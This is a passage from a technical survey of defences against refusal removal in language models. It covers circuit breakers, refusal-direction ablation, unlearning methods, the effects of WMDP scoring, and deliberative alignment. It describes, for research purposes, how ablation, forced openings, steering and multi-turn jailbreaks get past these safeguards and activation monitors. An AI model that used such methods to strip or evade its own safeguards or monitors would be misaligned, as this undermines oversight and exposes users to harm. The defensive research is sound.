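A model that resists ablation also does not necessarily resist further training. Brugere and colleagues briefly fine-tuned defended versions of Llama 3.2 1B on harmful examples. With every defence they tried, including ReFAT, the model's harm score ended within 0.07 of the undefended model's score of 0.727. They did not test DeepRefusal or fail-closed alignment.

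The largest models in these studies have 14 billion parameters, and the ablation results for fail-closed alignment only cover models with up to 9 billion. None of the fail-closed experiments used a model trained to reason before answering. Coalson and Hong expect that such models may refuse through different, possibly non-linear mechanisms, in which case a method that looks for one linear direction per round might not apply directly.

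For the models they did train, they also left out a more basic test. They removed either the ten old directions together or one new direction alone, but never searched the finished model for several new directions and removed those together. Doing so would show whether its refusals depend on a few more directions of the same kind or on something that directions cannot describe.

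## Representation rerouting, also called circuit breakers

Most of the methods so far train a model to refuse under harder conditions. Coalson and Hong's version of Llama 3 8B shows a limit of this approach. It refused with ten directions removed, but complied with most harmful requests once an attacker had written the first words of its answer. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) instead changed the activations a model forms while processing harmful content, so that it can't continue a harmful answer even after starting one. They call the general idea circuit breaking and their main version representation rerouting. Under attack, a model trained this way often begins a harmful answer and then lapses into meaningless text.

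### The two losses

Training compares the model with a frozen copy of itself on two sets of text. The circuit-breaker set contains harmful requests and harmful answers, which the researchers generated with an uncensored model. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and XSTest prompts and, for Llama 3, refusals of harmful requests. Write $h$ for an activation in the frozen copy and $h'$ for the same activation in the model under training. For harmful text $x_s$ and retained text $x_r$, the losses are

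$$\mathcal{L}_s = \text{ReLU}\left(\frac{h(x_s)\cdot h'(x_s)}{\lVert h(x_s)\rVert\,\lVert h'(x_s)\rVert}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \lVert h(x_r) - h'(x_r)\rVert_2$$

The first is the cosine similarity between the old and new activations, with negative values replaced by zero. The second is the distance between them. At step $t$ of $T$, the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)\mathcal{L}_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r$$

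so training begins with all the weight on rerouting and ends with equal weight on both.

Suppose the original activation on a piece of harmful text is (1, 3). At the start of training the new activation is the same, so the cosine is 1. If training moves it to (3, 1), the cosine is 6/10 = 0.6. At (3, −1) the cosine and the loss are both 0. Moving past a right angle to (−1, −3) would make the cosine −1, but the loss would stay at 0. This loss also doesn't depend on the activation's length, so (30, −10) gives the same loss as (3, −1). For retained text, a move from (1, 1) to (1.3, 1.4) gives a loss of 0.5.

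Zou and colleagues also tried pushing activations towards a random vector, as the unlearning method RMU does, but on Llama 3 this version did not converge. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) describes a successor called RepBend, which replaces cosine similarity with a distance and adds a term that makes harmful activations resemble one another.

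Training takes little compute because the method doesn't have to search for attacks. Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 for 150 steps, which took 20 minutes on one GPU.

### Why a refusal direction might survive

For Llama 3, the researchers tried to preserve the existing refusal mechanism by putting refusals in the retain set, to keep the corresponding activations unchanged. They also added harmful answers without the requests to the circuit-breaker set, so that the model would process harmful content without its refusal mechanism interfering. Adding these answers lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. Leaving the refusals out of the retain set lowered it further, to 0.6%, but made the model less capable.

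If rerouting works as intended, the refusal direction at the end of the prompt should survive, and rerouting should act as a second safeguard. Ablating the direction would stop the model from refusing, but rerouting would make its harmful answer incoherent. The ablated model would rarely comply with harmful requests, even though refusal was as easy to remove as before. To distinguish this from robust refusal, researchers have to check whether the ablated model declines or produces nonsense.

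The training doesn't guarantee this outcome, though. Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss to both the requests and the answers in the circuit-breaker set. The activation at the end of a request is the same whether a refusal or a harmful answer follows. The rerouting loss therefore pushes activations on some harmful requests away from their original direction, while the retain loss holds activations on similar requests in place. Mistral 7B's retain set contained no refusals, so its refusal direction had less protection.

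The cosine loss also does not determine the refusal component of a rerouted activation. If the refusal direction in the example above is (1, 0), the original activation (1, 3) has a refusal component of 1. Rerouting it to either (3, −1) or (−3, 1) brings the loss to zero, but the first raises the refusal component to 3 and the second lowers it to −3.

### Robustness as measured in 2024

Zou and colleagues tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on HarmBench requests, with R2D2 as the adversarially trained comparison for Mistral. The figures are rates of harmful compliance:

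| Attack | Mistral, original | Mistral, R2D2 | Mistral, rerouted | Llama 3, original | Llama 3, rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Optimised suffix | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Forced opening | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Steering away from refusal | 73.7% | 30.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of ten settings | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

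R2D2 did better than rerouting only on translated requests and on optimised suffixes, which it had been trained against. Rerouting had little effect on general ability. Llama 3's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 8.05 to 8.00. But the refusal rate on 500 harmless requests from real users rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

The results on forced openings are what we would expect from a safeguard that acts after an answer has begun. The study came closest to testing a refusal direction with steering, which is a weaker test than ablation.

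Protection also depended on which harms the circuit-breaker set covered. Models trained on a single category resisted requests in that category well, but training on a narrow category, such as cybercrime, gave less protection against other categories than training on a broad one.

### Activations during a harmful answer

To check whether rerouting had changed the activations as intended, Zou and colleagues gave Llama 3 the opening of a set of harmful instructions and compared its activations token by token, with and without rerouting. At layer 5 the activations stayed similar, as expected, because the researchers had applied the loss only at layers 10 and 20. From layer 10 onwards, the cosine similarity changed sharply while the model was still reading the opening. The activation vectors also often became much longer, which the loss neither required nor prevented.

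Mistral behaved the same way on two such openings. When the researchers disguised a key word in one of them, the change appeared only after the model started writing. The cosines then fell slightly, while the activations in later layers grew much longer.

These plots show that rerouting changes activations on harmful answers, but they cover only a few prompts. They also compare two versions of a model on the same text, rather than harmful prompts with harmless ones, so they don't show whether, or how far, the refusal direction turned.

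### A monitor in place of rerouting

Zou and colleagues also tested a classifier that reads the model's activations without changing them, looking for harmful content at each token of the answer. If it flagged any token, the system stopped the answer and substituted a refusal. They set the threshold so that the classifier raised about as many false alarms on ordinary requests as rerouting did.

Over five settings, from plain requests to embedding attacks, harmful compliance averaged 32.6% for the original Llama 3, 9.0% with a linear classifier, 6.8% with a small neural network classifier and 3.1% with rerouting. For Mistral, the figures in the same order were 80.6%, 19.0%, 14.3% and 11.2%. The reduction with the neural network was 87% as large as the reduction with rerouting on Llama 3, and 96% as large on Mistral.

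The monitored model has the same refusal direction as the original, because nothing inside it has changed. A model can evidently gain most of rerouting's resistance to jailbreaks without changing how it represents refusal, so we can't infer from the robustness figures whether rerouting changed that representation. The comparison probably overstates how well the monitor works, since the attacker didn't know about it and didn't try to evade it.

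### Removing the refusal direction

Xie and colleagues included rerouting among the baselines for DeepRefusal. They ablated two directions from each rerouted model, one computed from that model and one computed from the original chat model:

| Model | Original model, ablated | Rerouted, own direction removed | Rerouted, original model's direction removed | Rerouted, forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
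| Llama 3 8B | 92.5% | 1.2% | 48.0% | 0.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 90.4% | 66.0% | 7.9% | 5.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 78.9% | 39.5% | 27.8% | 0.2% |

Llama 3 was still vulnerable to ablation after rerouting. Its harmful compliance was 1.2% with one direction ablated but 48.0% with a more effective one, so the 1.2% figure alone would overstate its resistance. With the more effective direction ablated in each model, harmful compliance was 48.0%, 66.0% and 39.5%, well below the original models' rates but far above what a fully independent second safeguard should allow.

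Oddly, the original model's direction worked much better on Llama 3 than the rerouted model's own. Rerouting may have distorted the estimate of that second direction. If it changes activations on harmful requests but not on harmless ones, the difference in means will include that change along with whatever controls refusal. Suppose refusal contributes a difference of length 1 and rerouting adds a perpendicular difference of length 3. The combined direction then has a cosine similarity of about 0.32 with the refusal direction, and ablating it leaves 1 − 0.32², or about 90%, of the refusal component. But Xie and colleagues searched several layers and token positions for the best direction, and a layer before the rerouting starts should give a cleaner estimate.

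Llama 2 shows the reverse pattern, as if its refusal had moved to a new direction that works almost the same way as the old one. This probably has little to do with rerouting itself, since ordinary and augmented refusal training had the same effect on Llama 2.

For Mistral, the only direction tested came from a version with ordinary refusal training. After that direction was removed, the rerouted model complied with 0.2% of harmful requests, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the two models were trained differently.

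The columns for forced openings and ablation show that rerouting stopped nearly all harmful answers after a forced opening but let many through after ablation. Both attacks get past the decision to refuse, so ablation must also weaken the second safeguard, rerouting. Rerouting may detect harmful content partly by its component along the refusal direction, or ablation may change activations enough that harmful text no longer resembles the training examples.

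Xie and colleagues describe rerouting as partly abandoning refusal in favour of suppressing harmful answers, and criticise it for producing gibberish where a clear refusal would be better. They also report that it cut Llama 3's score on a test of school mathematics from 75.4% to 42.8%. This drop is doubtful because their rerouted Llama 3 and rerouted Mistral have the same scores, to two decimal places, on both this test and MMLU, which suggests a copying error. Zou and colleagues also measured almost no drop on the mathematics test, with 78.5% for their rerouted Llama 3 and 78.6% for the original.

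### Independent re-tests

*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) measured how strongly models tend to refuse before and after ablation, re-estimating the refusal direction for each defended model. On Llama 3 8B, ablation lowered the refusal score from 9.92 to 5.54 with rerouting and from 10.03 to 5.69 without it. This is consistent with rerouting leaving the refusal direction almost unchanged. But the score could have fallen much further even in the undefended model, so the ablation may have been weak. If the score reflects only how likely an answer is to open with a refusal, it would also miss any effect rerouting has later in the answer.

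Truong found no benefit on Gemma 2 9B either, where the scores after ablation were −16.02 and −16.01. But the rerouted model also matched the original almost exactly on every test of general ability, so the training may hardly have changed the model.

The same problem affects the largest re-test. Brugere and colleagues retrained eight models with the published settings and found an average harm score of 0.281 after ablation, compared with 0.455 for the undefended models. Four of the eight, including both Qwen models, scored within 0.005 of their undefended versions after ablation and within about 0.01 after a forced opening. Rerouting works best against forced openings, so the retraining probably had little effect on those four. In the other four, the average harm score after ablation fell from 0.438 to 0.088. Some of that drop came from damage to the models. Judges found 38% of the rerouted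 Mistral's answers incoherent, and 33% of the rerouted OLMo-2 13B's.

Brugere and colleagues then searched for better settings on Qwen2.5 7B. One resulting model scored only 0.013 after a forced opening, so rerouting was working, and 96% of its answers were coherent. After ablation of the difference in means, it scored 0.824, slightly worse than the undefended model's 0.801. This is the clearest case of rerouting that works against one attack but does not protect against removing a refusal direction. However, it comes from a single training run. Other ways of editing refusal out of the same model, including one that removes a similar direction with an added offset, also produced almost no harmful answers.

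Rerouted Mistral models resist the removal of one direction more consistently. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) reports that one such model largely withstood the removal of a single direction, but that removing several together partly reversed the protection. Those directions could represent refusal, the changes made by rerouting, or a mix of the two.

Some attacks also get past rerouting without touching the model's internals. Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-turn conversations, and *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) notes that multi-turn attacks have been highly effective against circuit breakers.

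### An added mechanism, but not a separate one

The evidence favours the view that rerouting adds a mechanism rather than changing the refusal direction. Rerouting stops harmful answers that have already begun, and in Llama 3 the original model's refusal direction still had a large effect after rerouting. Llama 2's refusal direction seems to have changed, but it also changed under other kinds of further training. The evidence doesn't support treating the added mechanism and ordinary refusal as independent safeguards, because removing one direction from a rerouted model often defeats both.

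None of these studies compared the refusal direction in a rerouted model with the one in its original at the same layer and token position, which would directly test whether rerouting moved it. Brugere and colleagues came close when they measured how well harmful and harmless prompts separate along the refusal direction in the original Llama 3.2 1B and in the version trained with INSEP, but they did not measure this in the rerouted version they had also trained.

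A second measurement would show why ablation gets past rerouting by repeating the token-by-token comparison of cosines and lengths during a harmful answer, with the same refusal direction removed from both the original and the rerouted model. If the two models' activations stayed close together, ablation would have kept rerouting from starting. If they diverged and the rerouted model still gave a harmful answer, rerouting would have started but failed to prevent that answer.

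## Unlearning dangerous knowledge instead of refusing

Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge that harmful answers need, whereas the methods covered so far aim to stop a model from giving those answers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues that unlearning makes a model inherently safer, because someone who gets past its refusals still can't extract information it lacks.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public set of four-choice questions that measures dangerous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The current version has 3,668 questions, and guessing scores 25%. To avoid spreading dangerous information, experts wrote questions about topics that lead to it, are closely related to it or form part of it. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable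 to combine the facts into a working plan.

A refusal direction may be the wrong thing to look for in an unlearned model. Suppose one model refuses to answer dangerous questions and another doesn't know the answers. Ablating a refusal direction could make the first model answer correctly. The second might start answering too, if it had also learned to refuse, but its answers would be wrong. A judge that scored only willingness would rate the second model unsafe, while a judge that scored usable help would rate it resistant to ablation. Neither result would show much about how the model represents refusal.

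Some unlearning methods also train the model to refuse. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) describes one that trains a model to refuse questions about the forgotten facts, even when it is partway through the original answer. This closely resembles augmented refusal training, so a refusal direction could well control the resulting behavior. Jain and colleagues' version of unlearning also trained the model to refuse. The standard losses of RMU and NPO, two widely used methods, contain no refusals.

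### RMU and NPO

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced alongside WMDP, trains on a forget set of hazardous text and a retain set of ordinary text. Let $h$ be an activation at a chosen layer of the model under training, and $h_0$ the same activation in a frozen copy. Before training, the developer draws a random vector $u$ of length one and keeps it fixed. The loss is

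$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\lVert h(x_f) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\lVert h(x_r) - h_0(x_r)\rVert^2$$

where $x_f$ is hazardous text, $x_r$ is ordinary text, $c$ sets the length of the target vector and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term pulls every activation on hazardous text towards the point $c\,u$. The second keeps activations on ordinary text where they were.

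Suppose $u$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $c$ is 10, so the target is (6, 8). Two pieces of hazardous text with activations (1, 3) and (3, −1) contribute 50 and 90 to the loss. Both contributions reach zero only when both activations are (6, 8), and later layers then can't use those activations to tell the two texts apart. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) criticises this collapse as more drastic than necessary and proposes letting activations differ as long as they don't help predict the next token.

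A model trained to unlearn hazardous knowledge usually doesn't refuse questions about it. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues, 2024) showed that the unlearning method RMU lowers the model's confidence in its next tokens on hazardous subjects, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) acts on the model's output probabilities instead. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, derived it from DPO by treating the unwanted text as the rejected answer and dropping the preferred answer. If $r = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the text's current probability divided by its original one, the loss is

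$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 + r^{\beta})\big]$$

An older method, gradient ascent, lowers the log-probability of the unwanted text without limit, and models trained with it soon produce gibberish. NPO multiplies the same gradient by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the text's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. With $\beta = 1$, this weight is 1 at the start, 0.18 once the text is a tenth as likely as before, and 0.02 once it is a hundredth as likely. Training therefore has little further effect on text that it has already made improbable. Zhang and colleagues also add a loss on retained text to preserve other abilities. On a benchmark of invented author biographies, their method could remove knowledge of half the authors with reasonable results, while earlier methods had difficulty removing a tenth.

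### The trace each method leaves

Under RMU's loss, hazardous activations should change along one shared direction. Training moves each hazardous activation $h_i$ by $c\,u - h_i$. In the example, these changes are (5, 5) and (3, 9), which have a cosine similarity of 0.89. If $c$ were 100 instead of 10, the similarity would be 0.999, because the original activations affect the direction of the change less when the target is larger.

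This shared direction has little to do with refusal, because it is random. Huu-Tien, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forgetting*, prove that a random vector's cosine similarity with a given concept's direction lies between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ with probability at least

$$1 - 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(d-1)\,\epsilon^2}{2}\Big)$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates, there is a chance of at least 98.8% that the similarity is no more than 0.05 in either direction.

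They also measured refusal, using a variant of RMU that adds $c\,u$ to each original activation instead of replacing it. On Llama 3 8B, a random $u$ lowered the WMDP score from 58.7% to 34.0%, while refusals of harmless instructions rose only from 3.8% to 4.8%. With a refusal vector as $u$, the WMDP score fell about as far, to 31.8%, but the model refused every harmless instruction. The retained text came from Wikipedia, so training may have done little to protect the model's normal response to instructions.

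Another variant trained the model to remove the refusal vector's component from activations on hazardous text. The WMDP score fell to 38.4%, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 98.1% to 1.9%. A model can evidently lose access to knowledge while refusing more, less or about as often as before. However, Huu-Tien and colleagues obtained their refusal vector from a classifier that separates harmful from harmless prompts, so the vector may partly represent harmfulness.

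NPO should cause a more diffuse change because its loss doesn't specify where activations should go. Labunets's lemma gives a rough idea of the difference. The first tokens of uniform refusals have a stable rank of 1, but the tokens that NPO makes less likely have a stable rank of 20 if the most common one makes up 5% of the hazardous text. NPO's gradients should therefore point in many more directions than those of ordinary refusal training, at least near the output.

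Li and colleagues tested a first version of their method, called CUT, which pushed activations towards those of a novice instead of a random point. Simple classifiers trained on the unlearned model's activations picked out the correct answers only slightly more often than chance, which the team took as a sign that unlearning does more than hide knowledge. But Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, found that much of the knowledge was still recoverable after RMU, NPO and preference training on refusals. RMU left a concentrated trace in the model, while the traces of NPO and preference training were more spread out.

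In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this fragility that also complicates the prediction for NPO. They split Llama 3.1 8B's activations on hazardous text into perpendicular components, ordered by how much the activations vary along each. Gradient ascent, which is closely related to NPO, mainly changed the few components with the most variance, and other unlearning losses did the same. The change may differ from text to text, as predicted for NPO, but still lie mostly in directions that many texts share.

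Changes along those dominant components are easy to reverse. In a simplified model of later training, the fraction reversed along component $k$ is about

$$1 - \exp(-a\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the component's variance, $T$ is the amount of later training and $a$ is a constant. If one component has 100 times the variance of another, training that reverses 99% of the change along the first reverses only about 4.5% of the change along the second.

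This suggests confining unlearning to the minor components, but that restriction alone barely helped RMU. RMU lowered the score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 28.7%, and later training on related material raised it back to 54.6%, or 53.9% with the restriction. Xiao and colleagues got much better results with a different unlearning loss and a similar restriction on the gradients. With their loss, later training raised the score from 20.2% to 37.2% without the gradient restriction and from 25.9% to 31.6% with it.

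### Moving knowledge into removable experts

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to move hazardous knowledge into parts of a network that its developer can delete. The method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

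REX adds new experts to every layer, copied from the experts that hazardous text activates much more than ordinary text does. Then, during training, hazardous text updates only the new experts, while ordinary text updates only the original ones and can't pass through the new ones. Extra loss terms train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and keep ordinary text away from them. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to the rest of the model.

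Developers usually train a model further before release, which can bring unlearned knowledge back. REX therefore restores the new experts during this training, so that they absorb most of the hazardous knowledge, and deletes them again at the end. Jin and colleagues tested three models with the same ordinary fine-tuning for every method. The figures below are scores on the biosecurity questions in WMDP, before and after fine-tuning:

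| Method | Qwen3.5 35B | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% → 84.0% | 83.4% → 84.5% | 78.9% → 78.8% |
| NPO | 76.4% → 76.0% | 76.9% → 77.6% | 65.0% → 67.8% |
| RMU | 44.1% → 78.3% | 37.4% → 82.0% | 29.2% → 60.8% |
| REX | 32.4% → 42.8% | 29.6% → 55.0% | 33.6% → 41.3% |
| REX, new experts left out of fine-tuning | 32.4% → 63.0% | 29.6% → 64.6% | 33.6% → 55.7% |

RMU lost most of its effect, while NPO kept most of its effect but had removed little to begin with. A model can evidently still choose the right answer to a question about a passage after it has become less likely to produce that passage.

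REX did best on all three models, and there is good evidence that the new experts hold much of the knowledge. Putting them back into Qwen3.5 before fine-tuning raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%. But deleting them without the RMU step only lowered the score from 83.2% to 62.9%, so more than half of the full drop to 32.4% came from ordinary changes to the remaining parameters. REX also lowered Qwen3.5's MMLU score from 82.4% to 77.2%. Across the three models, biology and health questions accounted for over half of the MMLU losses.

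The last row of the table matters most for a model whose parameters anyone can download. Someone who fine-tunes the released model doesn't have the deleted experts, so new hazardous knowledge can't collect in them. REX still did better than RMU in this case, but much of the knowledge came back. The low scores after fine-tuning therefore depend partly on the developer doing the fine-tuning.

Jin and colleagues measured knowledge, general ability and instruction following, but not refusals. The method does not target a refusal direction, so the released model may keep any refusal direction it already had.

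### Filtering the pretraining data

Developers can also keep a model from learning the material in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models after removing documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter discarded any document with at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining set. A milder version used a classifier in the final stage of pretraining to keep harmless documents that the blocklist would have removed. The filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

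The filtered models scored low on biothreat knowledge with no measured loss of unrelated abilities. They withstood more than ten times as much adversarial fine-tuning as the best post-training safeguards in the comparison. However, they could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering offers less protection when a model has access to a search engine. Representation rerouting helped prevent models from using supplied information, but no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

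Filtering whole documents also discards harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous subjects. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering worked better on larger models. An unfiltered model could match the largest token-filtered model on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the training compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The largest token-filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams.

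Rathi and Radford found that a model can learn to refuse medical questions that it couldn't answer correctly anyway. Models with token filtering generalised from refusal training better than the unfiltered model did. Earlier work on toxic language had pointed the other way, because models that had seen less of it in pretraining were harder to train to respond properly to toxic requests. A filtered model may still have an ordinary refusal direction, in which case ablating it would make the model answer medical questions, but mostly incorrectly.

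The result may not extend to every kind of harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. A model can probably learn toxic language more easily than virology from the data left after filtering.

### What a multiple-choice score measures

Most of these results rely on multiple-choice questions. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (November 2026) showed that this format changes whether a model refuses. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B each WMDP question in two forms, once as an open question and once with four options and an instruction to reply with a single letter. On open questions, Llama refused about 10% of the time and Qwen about 1%. With the options and the instruction, both almost always gave a letter, even for questions that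 Llama usually refused in open form. Their letter answers were about as accurate on questions they refused in open form as on questions they never refused.

The instruction to answer with a single letter caused most of the effect. On questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form but answered correctly by letter, the probability of starting with a refusal token was still about 0.5 when the model saw the options without any instruction. Asking for a single letter lowered this to about 0.05. Saying only that the question was multiple-choice left it between 0.34 and 0.52.

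Llama's activations changed in a similar way. At layer 11, open questions that it usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. The multiple-choice versions had a similarity of about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. Epifantsev and colleagues then switched off ten attention heads that push the model towards an answer letter. The probability of a refusal token rose from below 0.01 to about 0.05, while switching off random heads in the same layers had little effect. This supports the idea that choosing a letter competes with refusing, though refusal remained mostly suppressed. In Qwen, the difference in cosine similarity was much smaller, and switching off such heads did not restore refusal.

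WMDP scores can therefore reflect refusal as well as knowledge, depending on the prompt and the scoring. Suppose a model knows the answer to 60% of the questions and refuses half of all the questions, whether or not it knows the answer. If the prompt leaves room to refuse and a refusal counts as wrong, the model scores 30%, close to chance, and its knowledge may seem to have been removed. If the prompt forces it to choose a letter, it scores 60%. The second score is a better measure of knowledge, but it doesn't show whether the model would answer the same question from a user. Some evaluators, including Li and colleagues, compare only the probabilities of the four answer letters, so an ordinary refusal doesn't count directly as a wrong answer. Even then, training a model to refuse a subject could make those probabilities less informative without removing what it knows.

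Epifantsev and colleagues recommend reporting open-ended results alongside multiple-choice scores. For an unlearned model, graders would need to label each open-ended answer as correct, wrong, incoherent or a refusal, before and after ablating a refusal direction. If ablation turned refusals into correct answers, the knowledge was still in the model, blocked by refusal. If it produced only wrong answers, that would suggest the knowledge was missing or at least hard to reach.

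## Deliberative alignment and refusal that runs through written reasoning

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its final answer, so it doesn't have to decide whether to refuse by the end of the prompt. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI developed for its o-series models, trains a model to recall a written safety policy in its chain of thought and apply it. Every later token can read the chain, so refusal may depend partly on that text. Ablating a direction found at the end of the prompt might not remove this dependence.

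### Teaching the policy itself

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the training in four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Show it prompts together with the relevant parts of the safety policy, and have it write a chain of thought and an answer for each. A judge model that also sees the policy filters the results. Then delete the policy from the prompts.
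3. Fine-tune the model on the remaining prompts, chains and answers.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which the judge, still with access to the policy, supplies a reward.

After the deletion in step 2, the model can no longer see the policy but must still cite it in its reasoning, so it has to learn what the policy contains. In constitutional AI (2022), by contrast, the written principles shaped only the training labels. Step 3 uses the same loss as reasoning-augmented fine-tuning.

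Step 4 rewards the chain $z$ and the answer $y$ together, so the simplified update given earlier for constitutional training gains a term for the chain:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\, r\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(z \mid q) + \nabla \log \pi(y \mid q, z)\big)\Big]$$

where $q$ is the request and $r$ the reward. Chains that lead to good answers become more likely. But a model that had already settled on refusing, and then wrote a chain to match, would earn the same reward as one that reached its decision by reasoning. The training makes it possible for the decision to move into the chain without requiring it.

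An example from OpenAI is the best reason to expect such a move. A user asks, in a simple letter-substitution cipher, how to take untraceable payments for a porn site. In its chain of thought, the o1 model decodes the text, identifies the attempt to trick it, reviews the policy on illicit behaviour and refuses. At the end of the prompt, the model had processed only scrambled letters. Unless it deciphered them internally, it could not yet have identified what the request was for.

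OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests. However, the two models differ in more than their safety training, because only o1 reasons before it answers. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the policy contributed.

### How much the chain determines

The probability that a reasoning model refuses a request is an average over the chains it might write:

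$$P(\text{refuse} \mid q) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid q)\, P(\text{refuse} \mid q, z)$$

If the last factor is the same for every chain, the chain doesn't affect whether the model refuses. If it is either 0 or 1 for each chain, the chain determines whether the model refuses, but the prompt may still determine the outcome because the model may write a refusing chain every time it gets that prompt.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, measured this on four open models. Three learned to reason by distillation, which means training on text written by a larger model. The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, is a mixture-of-experts model with 20.9 billion parameters, of which it uses 3.6 billion for each token. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) confirms that OpenAI used deliberative alignment to teach it to refuse. OpenAI also trained it with reinforcement learning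 similar to o3's and filtered hazardous biosecurity material from its pretraining data, so it differs from the other three in more than its safety training.

Yamaguchi and colleagues took 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from five benchmarks and added 500 borderline ones for this experiment. They generated five chains of thought per prompt and five answers per chain, and scored each answer from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (full, specific compliance). They compared the standard deviation of all the scores for a prompt with the standard deviation among answers that followed the same chain. If a prompt has two chains, one always followed by a refusal and the other always by full compliance, the first standard deviation is 0.5 and the second is 0.

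| Model | Training in reasoning | Spread for a fixed prompt | Spread for a fixed prompt and chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distilled | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distilled | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | Distilled | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Reinforcement learning and deliberative alignment | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some drop would appear even if chains had no influence. If a model refuses 24 times out of 25 and complies once at random, the spread over all 25 answers is 0.196, while the average spread within chains is 0.4/5 = 0.08, a drop by a factor of 2.4. The distilled models' averages fall by a factor of two or less, so they are weak evidence on their own. Better evidence comes from individual prompts on which some chains always led to refusal and others always to compliance. In GPT-OSS the average falls fifteenfold, which this effect can't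 explain, and the answer almost always follows from the written reasoning.

The spread of 0.045 for GPT-OSS means that the model gave nearly the same verdict on most prompts whichever chain of thought it wrote. Either the verdict was set before the reasoning began, or the reasoning led to the same verdict each time.

### Early and gradual decisions

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested where in a chain of reasoning the outcome is determined. For each model, they chose 32 prompts on which different chains led to opposite outcomes. They cut each chain after its first sentence, its second and so on, and let the model complete the reasoning and answer ten times from each cut. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the completions usually had the same outcome after the first few sentences, and often after one. In GPT-OSS, the outcomes became consistent more gradually over the whole chain.

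Small differences in the wording of the distilled model's first sentence could change whether it refused. On a request about identity theft, the model refused in all fifteen completions after one opening that treated the request as another person's. An opening that treated it as the model's own problem to solve scored 0.98 for compliance. The same sentences had broadly similar effects on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was distilled from the same teacher. This resembles the shallow refusals that Qi and colleagues found in ordinary chat models, except that here the decisive words are at the start of the reasoning instead of the answer.

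Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may teach the form of deliberation without its function, but note that the two models also differ in size. The prompts differ too, because the researchers selected them separately for each model. The published examples for the distilled model include plain requests for help with identity theft and fake news. Those for GPT-OSS include a post arguing against surrogacy and a question about phrases that might unintentionally trigger thoughts of self-harm. The GPT-OSS examples are harder to judge, so a careful reasoner might take longer over them regardless of its training.

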